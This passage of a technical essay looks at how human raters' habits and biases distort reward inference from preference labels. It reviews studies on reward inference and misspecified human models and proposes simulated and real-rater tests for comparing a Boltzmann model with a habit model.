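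A more accurate reward model may also fail to produce a better language model. *RewardBench 2* (2025) trained language models with reward models that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on its benchmark, and the language models all performed about equally well. The benchmark was useful only as a rough way to identify the weakest reward models.

### The cost of misjudging the rater

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) asked how much a correct model of people's biases could help an observer infer their reward functions. They simulated people with eight departures from perfect planning, such as optimism, short-sightedness and random error. Each person had one of 64 possible reward functions and took up to 30 actions, and an observer used those actions to work out the probability of each reward function. For seven of the eight biases, some degree of bias revealed more about the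 reward than perfect planning did, if the observer knew the bias.

A driving simulation shows why. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whatever they wanted. Those who planned only three steps ahead sometimes left the road to overtake, but only if they cared enough about speed. With four possible reward functions, the observer gave the true one an average probability of 50% for the short-sighted drivers, but only 25%, no better than guessing, for the others.

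The choice rule for habitual raters has a similar consequence, although habit was not one of the eight biases. When one answer is better by 3, a Boltzmann rater with β = 1 picks it 95% of the time, so a label gives little information about whether the gap is 3 or 4. A known habit of favouring one side makes the choice less predictable when the better answer is on the other side. If the habit adds 1.5 to the log odds and the answers are assigned to sides at random, each label at a gap of 3 carries about 1.8 times as much information about the size of the gap as a label from a rater without the habit. At a gap of 0.5, it carries only 64% as much.

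When Chan and colleagues' observer treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational, its inferences could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour altogether. For example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because they never notice a larger one further away, and the observer infers that the larger reward is worth little more than the small one. Knowing the type of bias but not its strength was often enough to do better than the Boltzmann model.

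*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) is more favourable to the Boltzmann rule. The researchers estimated β by asking people to pursue rewards chosen for them, then used that β to infer unknown rewards. In simulations and a study with real people, the fitted β gave better results than a default value, even when people had systematic biases. Overestimating β harmed the results much more than underestimating it.

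Chan and colleagues' observer had a fixed β of 10, so some of the damage they found may have come from overconfidence rather than from ignoring the bias. A habit model should therefore have to outperform a Boltzmann model with a fitted β. But fitting β cannot remove the effect of a habit of choosing lists from the inferred reward. A lower β would only raise the inferred reward for lists, because the same log odds would require a larger difference in reward.

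### When a small error in the model matters

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how wrong a model of human behaviour can be before the inferred reward goes badly wrong. Their first theorem shows that when people choose from a continuous range, such as how hard to fire a thruster, a model can be almost exactly right about their behaviour and still lead to a huge error in the inferred reward. The proof uses a hypothetical person who differs from the model only in tiny intervals around the actions in the dataset. This construction does not work for a choice between two answers, because a small error in the model is then a small error in the probability of the label.

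The second theorem gives a limit on the damage:

average squared error in reward ≤ 2D/c

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person's choices and the model's predictions, both calculated at the true reward. The constant c measures how sharply the fit worsens as the reward moves away from its best value. The rater with κ = 1.5 chooses a list with probability 0.80, while a Boltzmann rater with the same reward would choose it with probability 0.62, so D is about 0.076. For the Boltzmann rule, c is p(1 − p) at the probability farthest from 0.5 in the relevant range, here 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The theorem therefore gives an upper bound of 0.98 on the error, which is actually 0.90.

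D depends on the true reward, which the developer does not know. Once fitted, the Boltzmann model also predicts that the rater will choose lists 80% of the time, so the divergence the developer can measure is almost zero. Hong and colleagues also assume that the data identify a unique reward, but labels from a rater with a settled habit do not identify one.

They tested the relationship on ten people who played a spacecraft-landing game. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. An observer who assumed near-perfect piloting would misjudge where they were trying to land. The researchers gradually blended the assumed pilot with an imitation of the real players, and the observer's error shrank steadily. This is encouraging, but the blend was certain to move towards the right model, and a developer who adds a habit term could be moving away from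 it.

More recent work has improved on the 2019 results on learning people's biases. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, trained a network to infer reward directly from behaviour, without a model of how people plan. The network came close to the maximum score for every kind of person in Shah and colleagues' test. It also inferred the reward for a task in which a robot arm had to pick up and place an object, from gestures that only reached towards the goal. A robot trained on that reward covered 82% of the distance to the goal, compared with 90% for one trained on the true reward.

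The method needs examples of behaviour with known rewards, and new behaviour has to come from the same distribution as those examples. The main robot experiments used 1,280 tasks with 100 demonstrations each. If two rewards lead to identical behaviour, the network can at best average them, weighted by how common each was in training. The method would handle the rater who chooses lists 80% of the time by assuming that new raters resemble earlier ones.

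### Rater models learned from data

Psychologists have also begun to replace hand-written equations with neural networks. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, question the many models that assume people track only a few running values. In their experiment, 862 people chose repeatedly among four keys that gave between 1 and 100 points, in amounts that drifted over time. The researchers fitted each model to most of the participants and tested it on others.

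| Model | Choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| Best hand-written model | 60.6% |
| Same structure, with flexible equations | 60.8% |
| Flexible equations that consider all four keys together | 65.4% |
| Flexible equations with a rich memory of past rewards and choices | 68.3% |
| Unrestricted recurrent network | 68.3% |

Better equations for the same running values hardly helped, so the hand-written model's main weakness was the information it stored. Its record of past choices covered only the last key. The third kind of network could build up a longer record, such as a slowly changing habit strength, which may explain part of its advantage. The network with a rich memory processed rewards and past actions separately and then added the results, so its success gives some support to a rule that adds habit to quality.

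The unrestricted network's performance is an estimated ceiling for the hand-written models. The network beat guessing by 43.3 percentage points, and the best hand-written model beat it by 35.6, or 82% as much. A developer could estimate a similar ceiling for preference labels with two networks. Both would see the current pair and the rater's earlier labels, but the second would see those labels shuffled. Both could learn the rater's general tastes, but only the first could use the order of the labels. If the first predicted 2 percentage points better than the second and a hand-written habit model gained 1.5 points, the habit model would capture about three-quarters of what the order can add.

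AI systems can now also write models that people can read. In *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026) had a language model repeatedly edit short programs, keeping those that better predicted choices and then simplifying them. On data from the four-key task, the best programs beat the hand-written model by 5.8 percentage points and came within 0.9 points of a recurrent network. Those programs were long and repetitive, but most of the simplified versions still beat the hand-written models.

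Two of the simplified programs contained an unusual kind of repetition, in which a person's tendency to repeat a key disappeared after they chose a different key once. The researchers went back to the data and found that, beyond a certain length, longer runs on one key made people less likely to return to it after an interruption. The repetition rule predicts the opposite. Suppose a rater with κ = 1.5 and α = 0.1 starts without a habit and the answers are equally good. After choosing left five times and then right once, the rater would return to the left 60% of the time. After 20 choices of left and one of right, the figure would be 74%. A developer could check which pattern raters follow, although people in the experiment may have switched keys because the payments kept changing.

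Kasenberg and colleagues warn that a program that fits well may not describe what the brain does. Preference labels add a further problem because the reward is unknown. In the four-key task, the researchers could separate the effects of reward and repetition because they knew how many points each choice had earned. But if a network correctly predicts that a rater will choose lists 80% of the time, that doesn't show whether the rater likes lists. The ceiling would also miss most slow habits, because the order of the labels adds so little to prediction.

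### A cheaper alternative

Before adopting a full habit model, a developer could add two terms to the Boltzmann rule:

P(left) = σ(b + βΔr + c·s)

Here b is a fixed bias toward the left option, and s is 1 if the rater's last choice was left and −1 if it was right. This is the habit rule with α = 1.

These terms are probably enough to model side habits if the developer randomises positions. The constant b accounts for a stable lean towards one side. If a rater has no overall lean and κ = 1.5, a slow habit (α = 0.01) would vary so little that ignoring it would shrink the inferred quality gaps by only about 1%. A fast habit (α = 0.1) would shrink them by less than 10%, even if the model left out the last-response term.

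Habits of content are different. Suppose the developer replaces s with a record of whether the rater's last choice had a list, and fits each model to unlimited labels from the rater with κ = 1.5. The developer then uses each fitted reward to choose between two new answers, one with a list and one without. Apart from the list, the quality of each answer varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, and every model measures this quality correctly.

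| Model | Inferred reward for a list | Wrong choices | Share of the possible gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | 1.39 | 20% | 14% |
| Last-response term, slow habit | 1.37 | 20% | 14% |
| Last-response term, fast habit | 1.26 | 18% | 11% |
| Correct habit model | 0.49 | 0% | 0% |
| Habit model with κ wrongly set to 2.8 | −0.29 | 22% | 14% |

The possible gain is the improvement over choosing at random. The share of this gain that is lost is smaller than the share of wrong choices because most mistakes involve answers of similar quality.

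The last-response term hardly helps because a slow habit depends on hundreds of earlier choices. But overcorrecting for habit does as much damage as not correcting for it. Ordinary labels could easily lead to overcorrection, since even 2,000 of them leave a random error of about 0.7 in κ for a slow habit.

### Testing with simulated raters

The developer can first compare the models on simulated labels, where the true reward is known. A good way to simulate them is to take real prompts and answers and treat an existing reward model's scores as the true reward. This preserves awkward features of real data, such as longer answers often being better.

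The developer then simulates several kinds of rater with realistic numbers of labels:

| Simulated rater | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann | A habit model may find a habit that does not exist and remove part of a real preference. |
| Repeats the same side | The Boltzmann model may underestimate differences in quality. |
| Repeats the same kind of answer | The Boltzmann model and the cheaper alternative may treat the habit as a preference. |
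| Model-free, with occasional quality checks | The repetition model may miss changes that follow the results of the checks. |

The developer fits the Boltzmann model, the cheaper alternative, the repetition model and the model-free model to every set of labels. The comparison needs a confusion matrix and three scores. The first score is how well each model predicts each rater's later labels, using the earlier ones as history. The second is how often the fitted reward ranks two new answers correctly. For the third, the developer picks the answer with the highest fitted reward for each prompt and measures how much worse it is than the truly best one. If the models differ on this last score, the developer can train a small language model on each reward to see whether the difference remains after training.

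The simulated raters should also include some that match none of the models, because a habit model that helps only when its equations are exactly right would be a poor choice for real raters. One simulated rater could lose its habit after a single different choice, as in Kasenberg and colleagues' programs, and another could slowly come to like lists.

### Testing with real raters

The reward of real raters is unknown, so the developer needs careful re-judgements as a reference. The same raters could judge some pairs again after a break, in small batches, with plenty of time and the sides randomised. If the raters are supposed to apply a company's policy, experts on that policy could make the judgements instead. The developer should finish fitting the models before collecting these judgements, so that they cannot influence the fit.

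Most pairs would reveal little about which model is better. In the example above, the Boltzmann and habit models make different predictions for only 20% of the pairs in which one answer has a list. It would save effort to re-judge mainly the pairs where the predictions differ, plus a random sample of the others to catch mistakes that both models make.

The developer should then train one language model on each reward, starting from the same model and using the same prompts. *RewardBench 2* found that results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different model family than the language model being trained, or had learned from different prompts. Such a drop could hide the effect of the habit correction. People who do not know which model wrote which answer would then compare the answers. As with the test for repeated sides, detecting a 55% win rate for the habit-corrected model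 would take about 780 independent comparisons. Detecting a 52% win rate would take about 4,900.

Re-judgements can contain the same bias as the original labels. Chan and colleagues used simulated people partly for this reason, since researchers who misunderstand people's biases can also misread what people say they want. If raters still prefer lists out of habit when they have more time, the comparison will favour the Boltzmann model.

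A calibration task like Ghosal and colleagues' is a partial check. The developer could count the factual errors in pairs of answers, then ask raters to judge the answers only by the number of errors. If raters still favour answers with lists when the counts are equal, the rubric cannot be the reason. The developer would still need the same checks as after a change of rubric to separate habit from a liking for lists. Raters' habits may also be weaker when they are counting errors.
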